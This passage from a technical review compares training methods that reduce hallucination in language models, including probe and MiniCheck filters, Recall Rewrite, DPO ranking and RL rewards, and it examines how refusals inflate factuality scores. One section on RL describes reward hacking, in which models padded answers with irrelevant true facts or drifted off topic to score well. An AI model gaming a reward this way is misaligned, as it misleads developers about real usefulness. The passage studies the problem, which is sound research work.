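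The probe's advantage may also come from accepting vaguer claims. Claims that only the probe accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed than those that only MiniCheck accepted. For example, only the probe accepted that the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer published books, while only MiniCheck accepted that he became a professor at the University of Halle. A model trained on such vague claims may learn to write statements that are true of almost anyone in a profession. The length control equalizes the number of claims but not how specific they are.

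A test on TriviaQA gives some support to this explanation. A quiz answer is a single claim with little room for vagueness, and the probe had no advantage on this test. Mistral scored 71.0% with the probe and 72.9% with MiniCheck, and Llama 2 scored 64.8% and 65.8%. These gaps are small, though, and quiz questions differ from biographies in other ways too. Llama 2 also refused 60.7% of the questions after epistemic training, so it answered only about 25% of all questions correctly, compared with 60% before.

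Familiarity and vagueness can both contribute, since a model is more likely to know general facts about a person than specific ones. To separate their effects, an experiment would have to match the claims in specificity as well as number.

### Training on one domain and testing on another

The probe needs reference documents for only a few hundred subjects, whereas MiniCheck needs one for every training subject. A developer could avoid even that work if training in one domain made the model more factual in others. Newman and colleagues tested this with Mistral and Llama 2. Each cell in the table gives factuality with MiniCheck as the filter, then with the probe.

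| Tested on | Trained on | Mistral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Plots | 67.9 / 68.6 | 52.6 / 55.2 |
| Biographies | Medical | 50.5 / 56.8 | 46.6 / 49.2 |
| Plots | Biographies | 58.8 / 59.7 | 51.9 / 53.2 |
| Plots | Medical | 47.9 / 54.1 | 38.2 / 46.4 |
| Medical | Biographies | 52.9 / 53.6 | 49.1 / 49.2 |
| Medical | Plots | 50.6 / 52.0 | 47.1 / 45.2 |

Almost all of these scores are well above the original models' scores. The exception is Llama 2 on plots after medical training, which scored below its original 47.4% with either filter. The probe led in eleven of twelve comparisons. Its average lead was 2.4 points, about half its lead within a domain.

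Some of what transfers between domains may be a tendency to write less. Mistral's medical explanations had 66.4 claims before any training and about 24 after epistemic training on biographies. After epistemic training on plots, Mistral refused 44.5% of biography requests. The cross-domain tests had no random-filter control, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from selecting better claims.

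They also do not show that a probe works outside the domain it learned from, because the researchers transferred the fine-tuned models and not the probes. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) did transfer probes between tasks that required models to stick to a given text, but the probes did not generalize. They suggested that each probe might have learned peculiarities of its own dataset, or that no consistent signal of hallucination exists.

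### How internal the probe is

The probe takes the model's hidden states as input, but it is trained on MiniCheck's judgments. Newman and colleagues still consider it internal because they fitted it on one set of people and applied it to others. This argument is partly convincing, because a few thousand weights fitted to claims about 250 people cannot contain facts about the other 7,207. Anything the probe detects about the model's knowledge of them must therefore come from the model.

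But a hidden state also reflects how a claim is worded. The probe might learn that short, general claims usually have support, and accept them whether or not the model knows anything about the person. In at least one case, the probe clearly responds to something besides knowledge. Llama 2's probe rejected every claim in the reference biographies, which is why that cell in the main table is empty, even though the set includes Barack Obama and Llama 2 surely knows that he was president.

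A useful control would be to filter Mistral's answers with a probe on another model's hidden states, or with a classifier given only the words. If either worked as well, the improvement would not depend on Mistral's own knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison, in which classifiers were trained to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own representation of the question or another model's. Where performance differed, the model's own representations were consistently better for factual questions but no better for mathematics. The advantage appeared from the early-to-middle layers onward, which fits the choice of layer 15. This makes it plausible that a probe can read knowledge specific to one model, but does not show how much of epistemic training's gain comes from that knowledge.

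Another problem is that MiniCheck both labels the probe's training examples and scores the final models, so a model could gain by learning to write what MiniCheck accepts. This could inflate the lead of both filters over random selection. It is less likely to explain the probe's lead over the external filter, because the external filter uses MiniCheck's judgments directly. The researchers also noticed that the true claims MiniCheck wrongly rejects tend to be vague, an error that would lower the scores of the probe's models. Grading the same answers with a different verifier would help show whether MiniCheck's dual role affected the results.

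A later method avoids the loss of detail but has a similar grading problem. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as the reward in reinforcement learning to teach Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct claims that other probes had flagged. The probes learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web for factual claims. The same grading system scored the results, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. On its own, the trained model hallucinated 10% less and made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6). The paper's headline reduction of 58% requires the probes to keep running while the model writes, so that it can correct flagged claims.

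## Five ways of building the training set compared under one setup

The first tests of FLAME, UNITcut and epistemic training used different models and prompts, so their published gains are hard to compare. In August 2026, Becker and colleagues trained one base model on five versions of the same instruction set. One version keeps the original human answers, one follows FLAME and one follows UNITcut. The other two use new methods. Evidence Rewrite has the base model write answers and checks them against Wikipedia. Recall Rewrite quizzes the base model on the claims in the human answers.

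The base model is Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The prompts are 3,468 English requests from Open Assistant, the volunteer-written collection that Lin and colleagues used for FLAME. Each training run lasted five epochs and used the same settings.

### Evidence Rewrite

Like FLAME, Evidence Rewrite has the base model answer prompts that call for facts and keeps the human answers for the rest. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorts the prompts and carries out most of the later steps.

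1. The base model writes a short answer. It then receives that answer back with an instruction to write a version twice as long that includes new facts.
2. GPT-4o-mini splits the longer answer into claims.
3. A search program finds five Wikipedia passages for each claim, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether they support it.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes a new answer from the supported claims alone, or a refusal if too few are left.

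Asking a model to double its answer encourages it to make things up, but the check removes many of the fabrications, and more true claims remain. When Becker and colleagues left this step out, the trained model made a third fewer supported claims in biographies, and a smaller share of its claims were supported.

Suppose the base model's longer answer about Lise Meitner includes her birth in Vienna, a Nobel Prize in 1944 and a grave in Bramley. The check removes the Nobel Prize because that claim is false, but it keeps Bramley even if the model guessed the village. Newman and colleagues thought such lucky guesses explained why their external filter did worse than their probe.

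### Recall Rewrite

Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer. GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, lists everything a student would need to learn in order to write that answer. The list includes knowledge that the answer uses but doesn't state, such as the three-line form of a haiku. UNITcut would miss this kind of knowledge. Claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and deductions from the prompt, always stay in the answer.

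For each remaining claim, GPT-5-mini writes five questions that should not give the answer away. The base model answers each question twice. GPT-5-mini then labels each answer by whether it entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If $e_j$ of the answers to question $j$ entail the claim and $d_j$ contradict it, the claim counts as known when

$$\big|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\big| \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\big| \le 2 .$$

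At least two questions must have an answer that entails the claim, and at most two may have one that contradicts it. The table applies this rule to the claim that Lise Meitner was born in Vienna, using invented answers.

| Question | Answers | Has an entailing answer | Has a contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which city was Lise Meitner born? | Vienna, Vienna | Yes | No |
| What was Lise Meitner's birthplace? | Vienna, Berlin | Yes | Yes |
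| Where did Lise Meitner's life begin? | Vienna, Vienna | Yes | No |
| Which city was Lise Meitner's family living in at her birth? | "In Austria", Vienna | Yes | No |
| What is the native city of Lise Meitner? | Prague, Vienna | Yes | Yes |

All five questions have an entailing answer and two have a contradicting one, so the claim just passes. The answer "In Austria" is too vague to count either way. If that answer had been "Berlin", a third question would have had a contradicting answer and the claim would have failed, even though seven of the ten answers would still have been correct.

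The rule is therefore strict when the model's errors are specific. If every wrong answer contradicts the claim, at least three questions need two correct answers each. For a model that answers correctly with probability $p$, independently each time, the chance of passing is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,p^{2i}\,(1-p^2)^{5-i},$$

which is 95% at $p=0.9$, 48% at $p=0.7$ and 10% at $p=0.5$. Recall Rewrite can thus discard many facts that the model recalls some of the time, and Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by training on such facts. If the model's errors are merely vague, the rule is lenient, and two correct answers to different questions are enough.

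Finally, GPT-5-mini edits the human answer to remove anything that states or implies an unknown claim. If too little is left, it replaces the answer with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

### What the quiz removed

The edits were mostly light. About 79% of the claims that needed stored knowledge passed the quiz. Excluding the 302 answers that became refusals, the median answer kept 97% of its characters, and more than a third lost no claims.

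Recall Rewrite removed some true claims. One human answer put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model generated 27% in all ten of its answers, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so Recall Rewrite deleted the correct figure. It would also keep a familiar falsehood such as the Einstein myth, because no step checks whether a claim is true.

Faults in the quiz caused other removals. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, and all five questions asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the ten answers had the right year, but the claim failed because three answers, each to a different question, named the wrong city. An almost identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed even though only four answers entailed it, because none contradicted it.

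Of the 8,199 removed claims, 392 had at least six entailing answers, and another 1,575 had no contradicting answers. About a quarter of the removals are therefore doubtful.

A model can also fail the quiz on a fact that its weights contain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested storage by having models complete the Wikipedia text that leads up to a fact, and tested recall with differently worded questions, some of which reversed the direction of the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without a reasoning step. Small models store less, so more of their failures will be on facts they haven't stored. Even so, "unknown" in Recall Rewrite means "not reliably recalled", and training may have been able to make some of the deleted facts easier to recall.

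### Results on WildHalu and biographies

Becker and colleagues followed Wu and colleagues' test procedure. They asked each model for a paragraph on each of 500 subjects from WildHalu, the benchmark introduced in *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), and for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. GPT-4 split the responses into claims, and GPT-4o-mini checked them against Google results or the person's Wikipedia page. The score is the average percentage of supported claims per response, with a refusal counted as 100%.

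| Training answers | WildHalu score | Supported claims | Refused | Biography score | Supported claims | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 74.4 | 8,059 | 2 | 34.1 | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 74.4 | 7,882 | 6 | 33.4 | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNITcut | 79.4 | 8,111 | 0 | 43.1 | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 78.3 | 7,842 | 1 | 39.9 | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.1 | 6,157 | 55 | 76.4 | 2,561 | 252 |

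FLAME brought no gain. Evidence Rewrite starts from the same self-written answers but adds a check, and it did modestly better, which suggests that false claims in those answers were part of the reason FLAME didn't help. UNITcut did slightly better still without using any outside source. Recall Rewrite had by far the highest scores, but it also produced the fewest supported claims and the most refusals.

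The gap between the two new methods cannot be attributed to internal versus external checking alone, because the source of the text and the editing model also differ. Evidence Rewrite filters the model's own answers with GPT-4o-mini, while Recall Rewrite filters human answers with GPT-5-mini. Newman and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running both kinds of filter on the same generated answers.

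### What the biography score contains

Recall Rewrite's score of 76.4 depends heavily on how the metric treats refusals. The model refused 252 of the 500 biographies, and each refusal counted as a perfect answer. The average for the 248 it wrote is therefore

$$\frac{500 \times 76.4 - 252 \times 100}{248} \approx 52.4 .$$

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) left refusals out of the average. Zhao and colleagues proposed a stricter score for WildHalu. A response gets 1 if every claim is right and 0 if any claim is wrong or the model refuses. The next table shows the biography scores, recalculated from the published figures, for three ways of handling refusals. The last column shows the estimated number of unsupported claims.

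| Training answers | Refusals count as 100% | Refusals left out | Refusals count as 0% | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34.1 | 33.6 | 33.3 | 9,000 |
| FLAME | 33.4 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 9,800 |
| UNITcut | 43.1 | 42.8 | 42.5 | 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 39.9 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 76.4 | 52.4 | 26.0 | 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite drops from first place to last if refusals count as zero. On WildHalu it would also drop to last, with 73.1 compared with FLAME's 73.2. A fair score for a refusal is somewhere between zero and 100%, because the model avoids inventing a life story but gives the user nothing.

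Even the 52.4 overstates how much better the model writes, because the model wrote about easier subjects. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's factuality fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so skipping obscure people raises the average even if the answers don't change.

Becker and colleagues' subject-by-subject comparison separates the effect of skipping harder people from the effect of giving better answers about the same people. Across all claims, 36.0% had support after training on human answers and 56.2% after Recall Rewrite. On the 248 people whom both models wrote about, the model trained on human answers reached about 48.5%. So roughly 12 points of the 20-point gain come from skipping harder people, and 8 from better answers. On WildHalu, where refusals were rarer, about 5 points of the 7.6-point gain come from better answers.

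The refusals were well placed, at least for biographies. The Recall Rewrite model declined to write about 252 people. The model trained on human answers wrote biographies of 248 of them, and in 224 of those, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had come tenth in the Eurovision Song Contest. Only one refusal, for the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, replaced a mostly correct biography. The refusals avoided about 5,100 unsupported claims but also left out about 1,400 supported ones.

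The model's refusals were less well targeted on WildHalu, where eight of the 55 replaced mostly correct answers. In one of those answers, about the blood thinner Lovenox, all 21 claims were supported.

When the Recall Rewrite model did answer, it was sometimes correct where the model trained on human answers had made something up. Qwen trained on human answers described Monocle3 as an electrical brain implant, while the Recall Rewrite model correctly described it as software for analysing gene activity in single cells. But the Recall Rewrite model also wrongly said that the Pokémon Glaceon has wings, and it made more false claims than the other model on 78 WildHalu subjects and 22 biographies.

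Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false claim does. In the biographies, Recall Rewrite produced about 2,500 fewer supported claims than UNITcut and about 4,100 fewer unsupported ones. That is an improvement if a false claim does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a true one does good. On WildHalu, it produced about 1,950 fewer supported claims and 720 fewer unsupported ones, which raises the threshold to 2.7 times.

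These counts come from automatic grading, which is sometimes unreliable. The fact-checker often accepted generic statements, such as that a singer had released several albums, even when the singer did not exist. It also found 15 true and only 4 false claims in another description of Glaceon that Becker and colleagues call largely fabricated. The scores exclude claims that the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted, whereas the original FActScore counts them as unsupported. In a separate check, *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found a model judge 94% accurate on long answers. A judge with that accuracy could reliably detect a 20-point difference, but probably not the gap between FLAME and the human answers.

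### The number of refusals in the training data

Recall Rewrite removes unknown claims from the training data and adds 302 refusals. Becker and colleagues tested different pass marks for the quiz while holding the number of training refusals at 100, which helps to separate the effects of these two changes.

With the usual pass mark but only 100 refusals, the model declined to write 66 biographies instead of 252. The pooled share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's 45.1%. Much of Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies therefore depends on the extra refusals. On WildHalu, the share fell only from 84.2% to 82.8%, still above UNITcut's 81.2%.

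Removing claims also made the biographies more factual in a way that refusals don't explain. A stricter quiz kept a claim only if both answers to at least three questions entailed it, which left 54% of the claims that needed stored knowledge. The model declined almost the same number of biographies (65), but the share of supported claims rose to 49.8%, and their number rose from 2,989 to 3,198. On WildHalu, the stricter quiz didn't improve factuality, and the number of supported claims fell by about 800.

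### Changing only the share of known claims

To test the effect of unknown claims more directly, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts. Each had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims that needed stored knowledge, all were known in one set, half in another and none in the third.

| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | WildHalu claims supported | WildHalu refused | Biography claims supported | Biographies refused |
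|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

The set with only known claims produced the most factual model on both tests. The models trained on the other two sets barely differed from each other in factuality. If each unknown claim did a fixed amount of harm, as in Gekhman and colleagues' linear formula, the set with no known claims should have produced clearly the least factual model.

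Answer length may hide some of the difference. Unknown claims are rarer than known ones, so the set with only unknown claims has shorter training answers. The model trained on it also wrote less, about 19 claims per biography compared with 22 for the half-known set. A moderate share of unknown claims may also be enough to cause most of the damage, but finding where the damage begins would require testing sets between 50% and 100%. Becker and colleagues' tables give one figure for each set and no spread across training runs, so small differences may be noise.

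The effect on refusals is much larger. All three models saw the same number of refusal examples, yet they declined 214, 13 and 4 biographies. One explanation, based on Kang and colleagues' account, is that when the ordinary answers also contain many unfamiliar claims, refusing is no longer the usual response to unfamiliar material, so the model learns to answer anyway.

The experiment therefore supports Schulman's idea that training on claims a model doesn't know teaches it to bluff. It provides less evidence about the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues studied, because five epochs is a short training run. Gekhman and colleagues had found that deleting unknown facts made almost no difference to accuracy after five to ten epochs.

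### Questions with no answer

A model that refuses more questions should refuse the unanswerable ones. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with questions that nobody could answer. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, some ask about an invented animal or medicine, and some are real search queries with a noun replaced by an invented word. Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

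Precision is the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses. The second-to-last column gives the share of answerable questions that the model refuses, calculated from precision and recall. The last column gives the share of all questions on which the model chose correctly between answering and refusing.

| Questions | Training answers | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused | Right choice |
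|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Human | 83.1% | 56.6% | 12% | 72.6% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 74.0% | 64.1% | 23% | 70.8% |
| Invented things | Human | 79.0% | 43.9% | 12% | 66.1% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 71.4% | 66.3% | 27% | 69.9% |
| Altered search queries | Human | 67.7% | 50.7% | 24% | 63.3% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 47% | 65.9% |

Recall Rewrite correctly refused more unanswerable questions on every test, but it also refused about twice as many answerable ones. Becker and colleagues emphasize its higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranged from 68.7 to 69.9. That is a weak result when half the questions are unanswerable, because a model that refused everything would score 66.7. The share of correct choices rose by 3.8 and 2.6 points on two tests and fell by 1.8 on the third, so most of the change comes from refusing more often.

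Refusing some of the "answerable" questions may still have been reasonable, because a small model may not know the answers. When UnknownBench came out, even GPT-4 answered only 53.7% of the unaltered search queries correctly.

### Effects on other abilities

Recall Rewrite did little harm to performance on four general tests covering coding, school mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions. Its average was 68.9, compared with 69.8 after training on human answers. The other three methods scored between 68.2 and 69.4.

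The largest drop, from 57.5% to 54.3%, was on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions about its format. The drop came entirely from the 30 of 541 prompts that the model refused, mostly requests for jokes, poems and riddles. It did as well as the other model on the rest.

It had learned this from its training data. GPT-5-mini had replaced the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" with a refusal, and had done the same to seven answers in which no claim had failed the quiz. Code was also a problem, appearing in 31% of the answers that became refusals and 14% of the others. A rule against refusing when no claim fails the quiz would prevent the most obvious mistakes.

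Accuracy on the mathematics test fell from 83.6% to 81.3%, and the model refused no questions. Becker and colleagues attribute the drop to variation between training runs, but only repeated runs could confirm this.

### Comparison with a full training pipeline

Commercial assistants are trained on far more than 3,468 examples. Alibaba's assistant version of Qwen 3 4B refused to write 243 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model refused. It still made 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many as the Recall Rewrite model. A model can therefore refuse often and still write detailed answers about the people it knows. Alibaba has not released the model's intermediate versions, so the source of this behaviour is unclear.

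The Allen Institute for AI published a checkpoint of OLMo 3, its family of open models, after each stage of training, so each stage can be examined separately. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the first two stages of this recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for the first and 150,000 preference pairs for the second. Becker and colleagues tested the three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, then trained its base model on their own small dataset, once with the human answers and once with Recall Rewrite. In the table, both scores count refusals as 100%, and the fourth column leaves refusals out.

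| OLMo 3 7B | WildHalu score | Biography score | Biographies answered | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after fine-tuning | 75.6 | 34.7 | 33.5 | 4,638 | 9 |
| Official, after preference training | 76.5 | 66.3 | 43.8 | 5,230 | 200 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 78.4 | 72.4 | 49.1 | 4,860 | 229 |
| Small dataset, human answers | 75.8 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 5,347 | 3 |
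| Small dataset, Recall Rewrite | 82.5 | 56.6 | 42.9 | 3,730 | 120 |

The official fine-tuning used about 600 times as many examples as the small dataset, but the factuality scores were almost the same. Adding more instruction data of the usual kind evidently does not fix hallucination.

On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite beat even the final official checkpoint. Refusals explain little of this lead, which is still about 4 points on the answered prompts. However, Recall Rewrite made 7% fewer supported claims. On biographies, the final checkpoint did better, with higher accuracy when it answered and about 18 supported claims per biography, compared with 10 for Recall Rewrite.

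Recall Rewrite also behaved differently on the two base models. The OLMo training data contained 292 refusals, almost as many as the 302 for Qwen, but the OLMo model refused fewer than half as many biography requests as the Qwen model. A developer could not predict the refusal rate from the training data alone. The comparison covered only two models, both small, so it is unclear how the method would work on a large one, which would fail fewer of the quiz questions.

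Becker and colleagues see cost as an obstacle to using Recall Rewrite on larger datasets. The OpenAI models cost $44 for the whole set, or about 1.3 cents per example, close to the price of KCA's much shorter exams. At that rate, 2.1 million examples would cost about $27,000, which is small next to a large developer's budget. The base model would also have to give about 240 million quiz answers. About two thirds of the money went on extracting claims and writing questions, and a developer could reuse those claims and questions for another base model.

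The data may be the harder problem, because large instruction sets contain a lot of code and multi-step reasoning, where the quiz and the rewriting worked worst. Becker and colleagues also did not put a Recall Rewrite model through preference training or reinforcement learning, so its gains might add to the gains from those later stages or largely duplicate them.

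## Verification used to rank answers: preference training and reinforcement learning

A filter deletes unwanted claims from the training text, but the model may still produce them because training on the remaining text does little to make them less probable. A check can also rank answers the model has written. The worse answer then stays in the training data, and the model learns to make it less likely.

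### One preference pair

Suppose a model writes two biographies of Lise Meitner. According to the first, she was a physicist, was born in Vienna, worked with Otto Hahn in Berlin, explained fission with Otto Frisch and died in Oxford. According to the second, she was a physicist, was born in Vienna, won the Nobel Prize in 1944, died in Cambridge and is buried in Graz. A checker with good sources supports four of the first five claims and three of the second five, so the first biography becomes the preferred answer $y_w$ and the second the rejected answer $y_l$. DPO then minimizes

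$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the request, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start, the ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 1 for both biographies and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the first biography and halving that of the second lowers the loss to 0.63. The loss depends only on how large the first ratio is relative to the second, so it also falls if both biographies become less probable but the second's probability drops by a larger factor.

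Each biography gets a single label, so training on this pair makes the false claim about Oxford more probable and the true claim about Cambridge less probable. Such mistakes should partly cancel over many pairs, since false claims will appear more often in the lower-ranked answers. Both answers also need to come from the model's own knowledge. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer retrieval-assisted biographies to unassisted ones, it became much less accurate.

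### Ranking by Wikipedia or by confidence

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues first tried this recipe in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), using two different checks. They had Llama 1 7B write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. They paired every two answers to the same prompt unless their scores were equal, so ten biographies of one person gave up to 45 pairs.

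The external check was FActScore, with Wikipedia as its source. For the internal check, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers. This measures the model's confidence in its most common answer, even when that answer differs from the claim. If 18 of the 20 answers give Vienna as Meitner's birthplace, a claim that she was born in Graz still scores 0.9.

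The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer, for 59 new people and 50 new conditions.

| Model and training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, fine-tuning only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 1, ranked by Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 1, ranked by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
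| Llama 2, fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2, ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2, ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

In all four comparisons, ranking answers by agreement with Wikipedia reduced errors without losing correct facts. Ranking by model confidence removed about as many errors from biographies but lost some correct facts, and it slightly increased Llama 1's errors on medical questions. Llama 2's answers were ranked using Llama 1's confidence scores, so the Llama 2 results do not show how much a model improves by using its own confidence.

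FActScore both ranked the training answers and graded the results, so the scores could overstate the benefit of the external check. But people hired to check the answers also found a large gain, from 58% to 85% correct for Llama 1's biographies. The style also changed, with GPT-4 rating the Wikipedia-ranked Llama 1 model less conversational than the fine-tuned one on 77.5% of 40 questions.

These are early results from small models writing about famous people, and they have not replicated reliably. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the confidence method on Llama 1 with fewer training prompts, and the average biography gained 3.3 correct facts and 4.4 incorrect ones.

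### Asking the model to judge its own claims

Zhang and colleagues used a more direct internal check. They showed the model each claim together with a question about it and asked whether the claim was true. An answer's score was the average probability the model assigned to "true" across its claims. They labeled the highest-scoring answers to each prompt as preferred and trained the model on these preferences with DPO.

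Without training, the models were overconfident judges of their own answers, so the researchers first trained them to evaluate those answers. A model answered about 82,000 questions several times each. A small language-inference model compared each answer with the correct one, and the judge was trained to reply "true" to right answers and "false" to wrong ones. Repeated answers stayed in the data, so answers the model gave more often had more weight in training. The ranking used no documents, but this training depended on correct answers from outside the model.

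| Model and judge | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, before | 7.7 | 16.9 | 30.7% |
| Untrained judge | 6.2 | 13.2 | 31.3% |
| Trained judge | 8.5 | 13.5 | 38.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, before | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5% |
| Untrained judge | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7% |
| Trained judge | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5% |

Most of the gain came from the training in self-evaluation. But Llama 2's biographies contained more errors than before, because they grew longer. The judge also remained weak on hard subjects. On exam questions from MMLU, it scored a correct answer above a random wrong one 67% of the time, compared with 60% before its training and 50% for guessing.

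### Rewards for supported claims

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, which go out of date as the model changes. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a reward function scores them. Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

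Reinforcement learning makes a model more truthful only if the reward favors truth. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks significantly increases hallucination, and proposed checking each reasoning step against evidence. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured 44.7% factuality for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on six tests of long answers.

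They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a reward based on VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims from an answer and looks each one up on the web. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}],$$

or −1 if the answer breaks the required format. The second term rewards detail. In the third, which is meant to protect relevance, a language model compares the answer with one from the original model.

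Each term discourages a form of reward hacking, in which the model scores well without being more useful. The simplest form is saying less, because one safe claim is easier to get right than fifty. Adding 1 to $T$ already discourages this, since one supported claim out of one scores 0.5 and nineteen out of nineteen score 0.95. The model can also drift off topic. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

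The table shows averages over the six tests. The win rate is against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Factuality | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on its best-checked answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Then RL, factuality term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
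| Then RL, factuality and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Then RL, factuality and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Then RL, all three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Then RL, all three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The run with the highest factuality produced the least helpful model, which padded its answers with general facts that were true but had little to do with the question. With the relevance term, factuality was 6.4 points lower, but the judge slightly preferred the trained model to the original. Weighting detail heavily brought the padding back. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version without the detail term as their main model.

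### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the graded score with a binary one. A verifier reads the whole answer alongside retrieved web passages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns 1.

Taken alone, this reward would favour very short answers, since a single error anywhere costs the whole reward. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The best possible model under such a penalty gives each answer the probability

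$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Every answer that passes has its probability multiplied by the same factor, so a detailed correct answer keeps its original odds against a brief correct one. A graded reward changes those odds whenever one writing style scores higher than another. In practice, the penalty has to be strong enough to prevent short, uninformative answers, which a test run produced when the penalty weight $\beta$ was 0.001 but not when it was 0.003.

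The table gives results for Qwen3 8B. The middle columns show the share of wrong claims in long answers and the share of wrong answers to short questions.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Wrong, long answers | Wrong, short questions | Alpaca Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on its best-checked answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
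| RL with binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

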